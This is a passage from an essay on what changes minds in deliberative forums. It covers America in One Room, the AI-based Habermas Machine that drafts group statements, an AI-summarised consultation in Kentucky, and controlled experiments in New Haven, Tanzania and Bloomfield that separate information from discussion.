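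But personal experience can bring out facts that a briefing omits. In the immigration discussions at America in One Room, many participants talked about relatives or acquaintances who were living in the country illegally. The parties moved significantly closer on all five of the divisive immigration proposals. Since the participants had also read the briefing and questioned experts, nobody can say how much the stories contributed.

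### Group statements written by AI

Moderated groups are expensive, so researchers have tried using AI for part of the work. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere built the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports their tests of the system with 5,734 people.

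Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted many group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicted how each member would rank the statements. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, and showed the group the statements that ranked highest. Members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it in response.

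People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The members' opinions often moved closer together after the process. The best statements reflected the majority view but included the minority's criticisms. The team found similar results in an online assembly representative of the British population.

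The participants exchanged written opinions through the Habermas Machine and never talked to each other, so people can converge without personal contact. But the system does not check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that welfare takes up a fifth of the budget, it can write a clear and popular statement based on that belief. People may also endorse a statement because it is vague enough to fit several views, which would be another case of people agreeing for different reasons.

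Later work has tested how well such methods scale and whether people are willing to use them. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in an online consultation organised with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. They submitted about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's, and AI tools summarised the results. More than half of the ideas won the support of at least 80 percent of those who voted on them. The list is useful to a local government, but people tend to agree on many local improvements anyway, so the result is weak evidence about whether the process can help with a bitter dispute.

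*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, reports a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Respondents were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI than one run by humans, and expected the one with AI to be worse. They were reacting to a description, though, and might change their minds after taking part.

### Separating facts from contact, moderation and time

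A weekend of deliberation gives people new facts, new arguments, a moderator, contact with opponents and several days to think. Comparing participants with people who stayed at home cannot show which of these changed the participants' views. Some experiments have separated the effects of a few of them.

| Study | Comparison | What the comparison leaves together |
|---|---|---|
| New Haven, 2002 | People who had discussed a topic and people at the same event who had not discussed it yet | Group discussion and experts' answers |
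| Tanzania, 2015 | People who saw a video and people who saw it and then attended a two-day event | Discussion, experts' answers, contact and time |
| Bloomfield Track, 2000 | The same jurors after receiving information and after discussing it | Information and the private thinking it prompted |

In the New Haven experiment, 133 residents discussed two local questions: whether to expand an airport and whether towns should share property tax revenue from new businesses. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* explains that the researchers randomly chose which question each group would discuss first, then surveyed everyone halfway through. People who had discussed revenue sharing had changed their views on it dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it had not changed theirs at all. Everyone had accepted the invitation, received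 the briefing and met the other participants, so none of those things could explain the difference. Discussion changed views on the airport less, probably because the local newspaper had already covered that issue heavily.

The Tanzanian experiment came closer to testing the effect of facts alone. Soon after the country discovered large reserves of natural gas, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues surveyed 2,001 adults about how to use it (*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, 2020). They showed 702 of them a balanced half-hour video and invited 401 randomly chosen viewers to a national deliberation in Dar es Salaam, which 370 attended.

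The video alone improved people's knowledge of the gas discovery by 0.13 standard deviations but had no measurable effect on their policy views. People who were also invited to deliberate became more supportive of exporting gas, by 0.27 standard deviations, and less supportive of handing out the revenue in cash, by 0.29. They still strongly favoured spending the money over saving it. The groups' views did not move towards those of their moderators or initial majorities.

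This result resembles those of the brief factual corrections, which often changed beliefs without changing opinions. But people invited to the deliberation may still have changed their views because they learned more. Their knowledge improved by 0.33 standard deviations, more than twice as much as that of people who only saw the video. They also had two days to work out what the facts implied, and experts to ask.

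In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, by contrast, Goodin and Niemeyer found that the Bloomfield jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion that followed. They suggest that the jurors had already been deliberating in their own heads. Jurors who know they will have to discuss a question may think harder about what they hear than people who watch a video. The order also matters, because the jurors received the information before the discussion, so it had the first chance to change their minds.

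Other studies have looked at the discussion itself. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, used a large event on American fiscal policy that had assigned people to tables at random, so differences between tables could show the influence of tablemates. They found signs of persuasion among tablemates, not the move to extremes that Sunstein had predicted. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, compared 19 forums by how consistently people who shared reasons also shared preferences. This consistency increased most where the organisers had first spent time helping participants form a group with common norms for discussion. Those forums may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment.

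Together, these studies make it likely that contact explains much of the warmth between parties in America in One Room. A correct figure about defence spending had, if anything, made partisans slightly more hostile to each other. The changes in policy views could have come from facts, arguments or both. Fishkin, who holds the trademark on "Deliberative Polling", also helped run the experiments in Dallas, New Haven and Tanzania, so tests by researchers with no stake in the method would be valuable.

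A better design would give every group the same two days, the same kind of moderator and the same mix of opponents, but provide the briefing and the experts to only half the groups, chosen at random. Researchers would ask everyone before and after which factual claims they accepted, and which policies they preferred and why. If only the groups with the briefing changed their policy views, the information would be the likely cause. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.
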